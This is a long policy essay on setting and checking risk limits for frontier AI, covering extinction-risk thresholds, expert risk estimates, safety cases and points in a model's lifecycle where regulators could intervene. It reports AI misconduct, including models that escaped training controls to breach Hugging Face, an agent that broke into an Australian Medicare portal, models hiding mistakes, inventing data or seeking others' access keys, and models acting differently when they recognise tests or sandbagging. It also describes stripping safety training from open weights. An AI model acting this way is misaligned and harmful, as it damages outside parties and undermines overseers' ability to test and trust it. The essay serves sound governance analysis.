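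OpenAI allowed for this argument in April 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), it became willing to consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic reports absolute risk as well as marginal risk. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and relies substantially on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must both approve the report. This makes the reasoning visible but sets no upper limit on absolute risk.

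### Proposed limits on the chance of extinction

Some researchers want a numerical limit on the risk from frontier AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested that the chance of human extinction from AI should be below 1 in 100 million a year. He argues that regulators already require nuclear plants to have a very low probability of meltdown, and that extinction would be far worse.

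Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a very powerful AI system before they build it. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three students named this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. Some scientists on the project had worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark estimates that the probability of losing control in a race to build very powerful AI is above 90 percent. He hopes governments would find it easier to agree on safety rules if several companies published their calculations.

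Building codes give another comparison. The American standard for structural loads aims to keep the yearly probability of a sudden, widespread collapse of an ordinary building below about 7 in 10 million, leaving aside earthquakes and other extraordinary events. When a building collapses, the people outside survive, and engineers can study the wreckage and improve the code. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, so tolerating a higher probability of it seems inconsistent. This is a good argument about priorities, but it does not show that the stricter limit is achievable for AI. Engineers know how to make a building strong enough, usually at moderate cost, and nobody yet knows what it would take to make advanced AI equally safe.

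Russell's figure also follows roughly from the method behind the NRC's goals, which allow a reactor to add a thousandth of the risk people already run. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) concluded from the long survival of the human species that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. A thousandth of that is

1/87,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/87,000,000 per year.

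The true natural risk may be much lower, which would make the limit stricter. Rules that allow a lower probability for events that would kill more people give far smaller limits. The Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for dams, 0.001 expected deaths a year, would allow an event that kills 8 billion people about once in 8 trillion years. No test or analysis could show that a risk is that low, so the dam guideline can't provide a usable limit for extinction.

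### A 10 percent chance within a decade

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of extinction from AI within ten years, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. If the risk is exactly 10 percent and the same every year, the yearly probability p satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9, so p ≈ 0.0105, or about 1 percent a year.

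One percent a year is about 100 times the British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.

| Standard | Yearly limit | How many times higher 1 percent a year is |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for a nuclear worker's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| British limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| American target for sudden, widespread collapse of an ordinary building | 7 in 10 million | About 14,000 |
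| Russell's suggested limit for extinction | 1 in 100 million | 1 million |

The two figures are not directly comparable because ONR applies its limit to one site, while Hubinger's figure covers a whole field. If ten developers contributed equally, each would account for about 0.1 percent a year, which is still ten times the limit. Hubinger's figure also concerns models that do not exist yet. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so the estimate is not evidence that any system now in use exceeds ONR's limit.

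The evidence for the two risks also differs. Engineers can base much of a reactor's risk assessment on records of pump failures and broken pipes, whereas Hubinger's number is one expert's judgement about something that has never happened. It could easily be too high or too low by a factor of ten. But it would have to be a hundred times too high for the risk to meet even the limit for one nuclear site, so a tenfold overestimate would not make the risk acceptable by nuclear standards.

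The comparison also leaves out what people would gain from AI, and what would happen if a cautious company or country stopped while others went ahead. The British limit doesn't have the second problem, because nobody opens a more dangerous reactor as a result of ONR closing one. If stopping one AI developer only gives the lead to a careless one, it could raise the total risk. This is a reason to apply the limit to every developer at once, ideally in every country, but it does not make a risk of 1 percent a year acceptable.

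### Do the benefits justify a looser limit?

Medicines regulators tolerate more risk from a drug that brings a larger benefit, and people expect very large benefits from AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of avoidable deaths, while a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people equals 80 million expected deaths. On those assumptions, the benefit and the risk are of similar size.

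Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one version, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction in return for incomes about 55 times higher. If each doubling adds less than the one before, society should stop much sooner or never start. The acceptable risk rises again if AI also greatly lengthens lives.

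These calculations show that large benefits can justify some extra risk, but they are a weak argument for accepting a risk of 1 percent a year. They count only people alive now or treat future generations very simply, though extinction would also prevent all later lives. They also compare fast, dangerous development with having no AI, when a slower and safer route might bring most of the same benefits. Likewise, the ALARP duty to reduce risk applies even to a plant that does more good than harm. Amodei does not argue for a loose limit either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, holds that good choices can make the risks very small, and calls for slower development so that safety work can keep up.

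### Consent

One view is that a company has no right to choose an acceptable level of risk for everyone, however carefully it calculates. A patient can refuse a risky drug, but an extinction caused by AI would also kill people who never use it, most of whom cannot vote in the countries where the leading developers are based. Koessler and colleagues partly agree, since they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

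In October 2025, Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement that goes further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The survey came from a group that campaigns for such restrictions, and few people object to requiring proof of safety when the question does not mention the drawbacks of waiting for it. Still, the survey provides no evidence that the public has accepted the risks developers are taking.

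Since it is impossible to get everyone's consent, the usual substitute is a decision by an elected government after public debate. But one country's government would represent only some of the people at risk of extinction. An international agreement would have a better claim to legitimacy, though it would be much harder to reach.

### The case against any number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not rely at all on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because they have records of millions of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike because they understand orbits. There are no past cases of extinction from AI and no established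 theory for predicting it. That leaves expert opinion, and nobody can check whether an expert who estimates 1 percent is a better forecaster than one who estimates 10 percent.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, later insisted that there had never been a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, as Compton's number implied, because the physics made it impossible. The test's safety depended on whether the physicists understood the reaction, and the probability added nothing to that understanding. An AI company could likewise report a tiny probability that looks scientific but rests on a misunderstanding of how its models behave.

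This is a strong reason not to let a company release a model just because its own risk estimate is below 1 in 100 million, but a weaker reason to have no stated limit. A company that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it writes down a figure, and outsiders can challenge a figure more easily than the word "low". A public limit can also guide rules that inspectors can check, such as how many attacks a safeguard must withstand. The NRC's safety goals guide rules for reactors in this way.

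## Estimating the risk of a frontier AI model

A regulator that set a limit on AI risk would also need to estimate the risk of a particular model. Koessler and colleagues (2024) doubted that anyone could do this reliably. Since then, researchers have tried to trace the path from a model's abilities to the harm people could do with it, and to quantify each step. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what those methods are.

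### From a model's abilities to deaths per year

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a very small group would engineer a virus and start an epidemic. The calculation combines six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share could carry out an attack before anyone stopped them, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. Righetti based the numbers on past terrorist cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists.

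Righetti then imagined an AI model that helped attackers plan and enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus. The brackets show 90 percent intervals.

| | Without the AI model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 million graduates who could make a virus | 1% | 11% |
| Capable graduates who would try each year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
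| Yearly chance of an epidemic, all attackers | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Attempts by graduates rise 22-fold, because eleven times as many could make a virus and each would be twice as likely to try. The total risk rises only about sevenfold, because people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for much of the initial risk, and the AI model only doubles the share of them who could make a virus.

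The top of the range for the yearly chance with AI is about 85 times the bottom. Whether that range is too wide depends on the limit. If a government tolerated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such an epidemic, even the lowest figure would be 15 times the limit, so nobody would need a better estimate. If the limit were 1 in 100, it would fall within the range, and the estimate could not show whether the risk was acceptable. Righetti also assumed that nobody added safeguards.

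Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. They had seen Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. A larger survey gave similar figures, though for any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median estimate from 46 experts was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

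### Why experts disagree

Opinions vary widely around the medians. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the same institute. A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 percent or less, while another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

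A small study of hacking, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows how such gaps can arise. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with an AI model's help, and told them that the chance without help was 25 percent. The researchers then described five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and asked for a new estimate after each, assuming that the model could solve that exercise but nothing harder. The fastest human team had needed five and a half hours for the hardest exercise.

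For that exercise, three experts in one discussion group estimated 70 to 75 percent, while two in the other group each estimated 38 percent. The first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second group thought the exercises were too self-contained to show much about real malware, which involves many connected problems. More exercises of the same kind would not resolve this disagreement. Researchers would have to watch people attempt the real task, or something close to it.

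Nuclear regulators had a similar problem in the 1980s, when two large studies produced very different estimates of earthquake risk for the same plants in the eastern United States. A committee led by Robert Budnitz concluded in 1997 that the disagreement came largely from how the studies had questioned their experts and combined the answers, and it set out a standard procedure for doing both. AI risk modellers could adopt a similar procedure, but seismologists had the advantage that they could check their theories against records of smaller earthquakes.

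In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the same research group later modelled nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Nine experts worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which could require each of them to make 50 estimates per round. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently having overlooked that value.

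Because the experts had little time, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five specialists, to produce the AI-related estimates for the other scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human experts' probabilities, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases by a factor of more than ten. In two scenarios, the calculation showed current AI reducing the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original data.

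Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that experts can see which step they disagree about. That is a good reason to build such models, but a regulator could not yet use one to justify refusing permission.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

Trials can replace some of these guesses with measurements. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.

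Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the true effect of AI could, by a standard calculation, be anywhere from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The models therefore probably did not provide the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario, although that scenario concerned influenza and people with science degrees. They could still have doubled a low success rate without the trial detecting it.

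AI seemed to help somewhat. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on the trial, reports that participants with AI got further through the procedures even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Experts had expected a much higher success rate. According to Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed, and the median virologist predicted 40 percent. When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately had started with a lower estimate of the outbreak risk, 0.18 percent.

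Experts underestimated how fast AI models would improve on written tests. Most of those in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey thought that no model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Yet experts overestimated how much the models would help a novice in the lab, and a regulator who relied only on test scores could do the same.

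Laboratory trials are slow, and the models in Active Site's trial are now more than a year old, so its result is weak evidence about current models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices answered written questions and wrote code, entirely at a computer. Regulators could repeat such a trial more easily for each new model, but it leaves out the manual work that Active Site tested.

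### Turning the evidence into a safety case

A developer needs a safety case to argue from test scores and risk estimates to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, which states the conditions under which the argument holds. The objective must concern outcomes, so showing that the developer followed a standard or used the best available tests is not enough to meet it.

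*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument for models with weak hacking skills. A much simplified version might run as follows:

1. Attackers would cause more damage with this model only if it helped them find security flaws, write malware or run an attack.
2. For each of these activities, testers chose exercises that are easier than the real thing.
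3. Testers gave the model good tools and many attempts, and it failed.
4. The model therefore cannot do the real thing either, so releasing this version with these tools will not noticeably increase the damage from cyberattacks.

A critic can dispute every step. Criminals might use the model for something else, such as writing convincing emails. An exercise might be harder than breaking into a badly protected hospital. Attackers might get more out of the model than the testers did, or the model might have failed on purpose.

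This kind of argument no longer works for the strongest models, since OpenAI has said that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Developers of these models have to argue instead that safeguards would stop misuse, or that monitoring would catch a model acting against its instructions. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have sketched a safety case based on monitoring, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for frontier AI.

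Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on long experience with software for aircraft and other critical systems. They warn that AI developers may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public. They say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the software against its specification. The mistakes came earlier, when engineers overlooked a hazard or wrote the wrong requirement, as with the 737 MAX.

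For a general-purpose AI model, the early steps are hard because developers do not know all the ways people will use it, and the later checks are hard because nobody understands in detail how it works. Developers therefore rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods "deliver very low confidence". They also object to developers who respond to bad results only by retraining the model, since safety then still depends on a component that nobody can verify.

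They recommend adding a separate safeguard that engineers can check thoroughly. A reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, to determine when to shut the reactor down. But no simple measurement shows whether an answer about biology would help someone build a weapon, so AI companies use classifiers, which are themselves AI models, to block dangerous answers. Someone also has to check that the safeguard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its platforms for human feedback, to which about 50,000 people had access. A safety case that cited the classifiers, without anyone checking whether they ran on this traffic, would have been wrong for 11 months.

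Bloomfield and Rushby see complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in writing a safety case. They want each serious doubt recorded, then either answered or openly accepted as a residual risk. Reviewers then have to judge how likely each doubt is to be correct. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes an experiment in which 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated probabilities over several rounds. On a selected set of forecasting questions, their estimates were better calibrated than those on the forecasting site Metaculus. But copies of one model are likely to share the same errors, so their agreement should give reviewers little reassurance.

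### How developers describe the remaining risk

Developers describe residual risk in words rather than numbers. The system cards OpenAI publishes with its new models mainly report which capability threshold a model has reached and whether the company considers its safeguards sufficient. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI applied the safeguards for "High" biological capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

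Anthropic publishes a fuller argument. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* treats sabotage by its own models as one of several threats. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 bases its case on what the company expected from earlier models and its training methods, the results of tests for dangerous goals, and the claim that the model could not undermine those tests. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than" for previous models. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In August, it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios.

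The August report breaks this risk down in much the same way as a fault tree. It lists eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers, and discusses how likely each kind of misalignment is and whether Anthropic would stop the harm in time. But it mostly rates these steps in words rather than numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether eight "low" risks add up to a low total. If each of eight independent routes had a 1 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the total chance would be almost 8 percent.

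METR's review of the February report shows that outsiders can find flaws in a developer's risk estimate. Anthropic had based its "very low" rating for automated research partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing unhelpful. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

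METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests after the model's release and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So the rating was probably right, but a regulator could not have relied on the report alone. METR could find these faults because Anthropic gave it unpublished material. Anthropic's independent trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi notes that the trust did not request one for the August report.

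### When a model can tell a test from real use

Much of this evidence rests on the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 0.1 percent of tests, a tenth of the true rate. They could correct the figure if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but the model's answers may not show this.

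Models can often recognise current tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models may well do better. To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers also try to interfere with the recognition. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

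Car regulators faced the same problem with Volkswagen, and from 2017 the EU added emissions tests on public roads. The equivalent for AI is to sample real conversations and tasks, as developers already do when they monitor for misuse. This works for common, visible misbehaviour, but less well for a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises, or one that deliberately performs slightly worse than it could on safety research, since its poor results look like honest mistakes.

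### Problems that older industries also had

The *Reactor Safety Study* had no record of large power reactors melting down either, but it drew on some data about pump failures, valve failures and human error, and used judgement for the rest. AI researchers can find similar data for parts of a cyberattack, but attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often conceal successful attacks. There are hardly any records of even the separate steps by which a model might escape human control.

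Reactor analysts could also start from a fixed design and list most of the ways it might fail. Jackson and colleagues consider this the crucial difference from frontier AI, which people use for almost anything. In the 1960s, chemical engineers who feared that their lists were incomplete developed a systematic search called HAZOP. A team takes each pipe and asks what would happen if there were no flow, more flow or reverse flow. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a similar search for AI. Assessors go through a model's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the areas of life it could affect, and trace paths to harm in both directions. They place each risk in a broad band instead of calculating an exact probability. The search should uncover some dangers that a list of familiar scenarios misses, but assessors have no equivalent of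 a plant diagram for checking that it is complete.

Unlike a failing pump, an attacker looks for the weakest part of a safety system. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council criticised a government assessment of bioterrorism for treating terrorists' choices as random events. Experts have also predicted attacks poorly. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, they put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. Nuclear regulators largely avoid estimating how often terrorists will strike. Instead, they specify an attacking force that every plant must be able to repel, called the design basis threat, and send teams to stage mock attacks. An AI regulator could likewise specify an attacker's skills, time and budget and require safeguards to withstand that attacker. It would have to update the specification often, because anyone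 who finds a way past an AI model's safeguards can share it with the world within hours, whereas a reactor's guards face attackers at one site.

Developers discover some of an AI model's abilities only after training, and the closest parallel is in medicine. Chemists cannot predict all of a drug's effects from its structure, which is one reason for phased trials and for side-effect reporting after approval. But a drug's molecule stays the same once it is on sale, while an AI model can gain abilities without being changed itself, when someone connects it to new tools or finds a better way to prompt it. Even an accurate estimate of its risk can therefore go out of date.

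## When in a frontier model's life a check can be made

A regulator could check a frontier model at about six points, from the training plan to the latest update. Stopping development costs the least at the start, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

| Point | What is known by then | What a regulator could refuse | Main cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Planned computation, data and security, with only a forecast of abilities | The run | Delay |
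| During training | Abilities of intermediate copies | Further training, or access to tools | Idle chips |
| Before internal deployment | Test results for a nearly finished model | Use by staff, or access to code and computing clusters | Slower research |
| Before public release | More tests, and experience from internal use | Release, or publication of the weights | Lost revenue and ground lost to competitors |
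| After release | How people use and misuse the model | Continued access, if the developer still controls the weights | Disruption for customers |
| At each major update | How the new version differs from the approved one | The update | Delay to repairs as well as improvements |

### From the training plan to the trained model

The earliest proposed check is a licence to train. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would require one for every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants would have to explain how they would manage the risks and shut the system down. Data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need their own licence and would have to know who their customers are. A data centre just below that limit would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could hardly avoid the training licence by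 using small data centres.

Officials reviewing such an application would know much less than officials reviewing a reactor design. Engineers can calculate from drawings how a reactor core will heat up if a pump stops. An AI developer chooses the data and the training method, but the model's abilities emerge during training. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) says the company accurately predicted the model's average error in predicting text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But that average does not show whether a model will be able to break into a hospital's network. A regulator could therefore refuse a training run because the developer's security is poor, but would struggle to refuse one because of what the model might do.

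Testers get their first direct evidence from the intermediate copies. Stopping at this stage costs less than stopping work on a half-built reactor. If 20,000 chips stand idle for two weeks and each costs $2 an hour, the bill is

20,000 × 24 hours × 14 days × $2 ≈ $13 million.

The developer also loses time to its competitors, but it keeps its work. It can resume training from a saved copy of the model, or go back to an earlier copy if training has gone wrong, whereas a builder cannot undo poured concrete.

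OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after models it was evaluating escaped their controls in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that its models behave as intended. These measures worked like a hold point, except that no law required them and OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

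The breach also shows where the comparison with construction fails. A reactor under construction cannot release radioactive material until the operator loads nuclear fuel. A model in reinforcement learning may already have tools and a route to the internet, so it can do damage while its developer is still building it. The closest equivalent to loading fuel is first giving a model those tools, which can happen long before deployment. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that an internal model nevertheless got limited access in September through a network misconfiguration, and that OpenAI again paused some training.

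### What takes the place of design review

Reviewers can still check on paper the isolated networks in which a model trains, the monitoring, and the limits on what the model can reach. People design these, so reviewers can examine them much as they would a reactor's containment building. For the model itself, tests on the trained system have to provide most of the assurance that design review provides for a reactor, and they should come before the model gets access to real systems.

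Tests before deployment also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company gave to a limited number of staff. The model behaved in unwanted ways that those tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the original tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. It judged everything they missed to be low in severity, so it restored limited access.

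This resembles the phased trials of a drug more than the licensing of a reactor. A developer could widen access to a model in steps, with a check before each. But a drug in a phase 1 trial can harm only the volunteers, while a model with a handful of users can break into the computers of people who have never heard of it. Limiting the number of users therefore protects the public only if the model's access to outside systems is limited as well.

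### Why internal deployment is disputed

AI developers now use their models for much of the work of building the next ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, and the company found that the model made them four times as productive on average. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

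A model that does this work can cause harm that a public chatbot cannot. Staff may use a version that never refuses requests, and may let it edit code or start training runs. If its goals are flawed, or if an intruder has tampered with it, it could distort safety research or plant weaknesses in the next model. Customers, journalists and independent researchers, who often find the faults in public models, never see it.

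Most rules tie their main duties to a model's release. Kwon and Casper trace this to product law, which assumes that a company first develops a product and then sells it. Laws in California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Staff may try a model on a few tasks and depend on it two months later, without anyone having decided to deploy it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also vague about internal use, as it applies to released models and "in some cases" to those the company uses internally.

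Tying the check to a model's permissions would avoid the argument over "extensive" use. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by the tasks it performs, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the developer's core systems. A rule based on this definition could require a check before a model first gets permission to change training code or launch a run. Inspectors could use access records to verify when the model got that permission.

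They would also have plenty to examine. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking how long a model works without human direction, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to get the model past the developer's monitors. Outsiders can find real faults this way. David Rein, who works for the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

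Developers worry that such disclosures would reveal trade secrets to rivals and show a badly behaved model how to evade its monitors. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish summaries and give the details confidentially to regulators or trusted auditors. The losses from waiting are harder to avoid. If staff really get four times as much done with a new model, a company that holds it back for a month loses about three months of work at the old pace, which gives it a strong reason to start using the model early and describe that use as testing.

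Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, thinks it practical in principle to require an evaluation before a model helps to develop its successor. He asks who would set the criteria, and doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a developer can use a model for internal research, since public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. Such a rule would also expose customers to a model before the developer's own staff had worked with it for long. An evaluation that gives the model realistic research tools inside an isolated network would test for the relevant danger more directly.

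### Public release and open weights

By the time of public release, testers have a finished model and often months of internal experience with it. The companies' own rules are clearest at this stage. Under its governance framework, OpenAI does not release a model while the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it treats the abilities found in one round of tests as a minimum, because users may get more out of the model later. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and a delay at this point means lost sales, as when the company held back Astra in August. A check at release also comes too late to prevent theft or harm during internal use.

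A mistake at release is partly reversible if customers reach the model through the developer's servers. But once the developer has published the weights, a regulator that later finds a dangerous ability has nobody to send a recall order to. Reactors and aircraft don't pose this problem, because the authorities know where each one is and who operates it.

Safeguards trained into a model can be removed once its weights are published. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used one graphics chip and less than $200 to remove the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model, whose weights Meta had published. A check before open release therefore has to test what the model can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking,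 and found that even this version stayed below the company's "High" threshold.

Open weights let independent researchers study a model closely and let users keep their data on their own computers, and no single company can cut those users off. If even the worst version of a model can do little harm, these are good reasons to publish its weights. For a stronger model, a regulator could first require some months of access through the developer's servers, so that misuse shows up while the developer can still withdraw the model. The delay would not prove the model safe, since attackers can do more with the weights than with an account. It would also achieve little if a developer in another country had already published an equally capable model.

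### What incident reports catch, and how late

Regulators of other industries depend heavily on what operators report after release and during internal use. OpenAI's disclosures give an idea of what such reports would contain for AI. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes some in which models hid their mistakes or invented missing data. In others, models searched public code for other people's access keys, or used an internal software store to pass answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

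These cases show dangers that a test score would miss, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. All four cases it added in mid-October dated from June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September.

The best documented case is the breach of an Australian government website. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one health agency, it broke into the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

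| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email in a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
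| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

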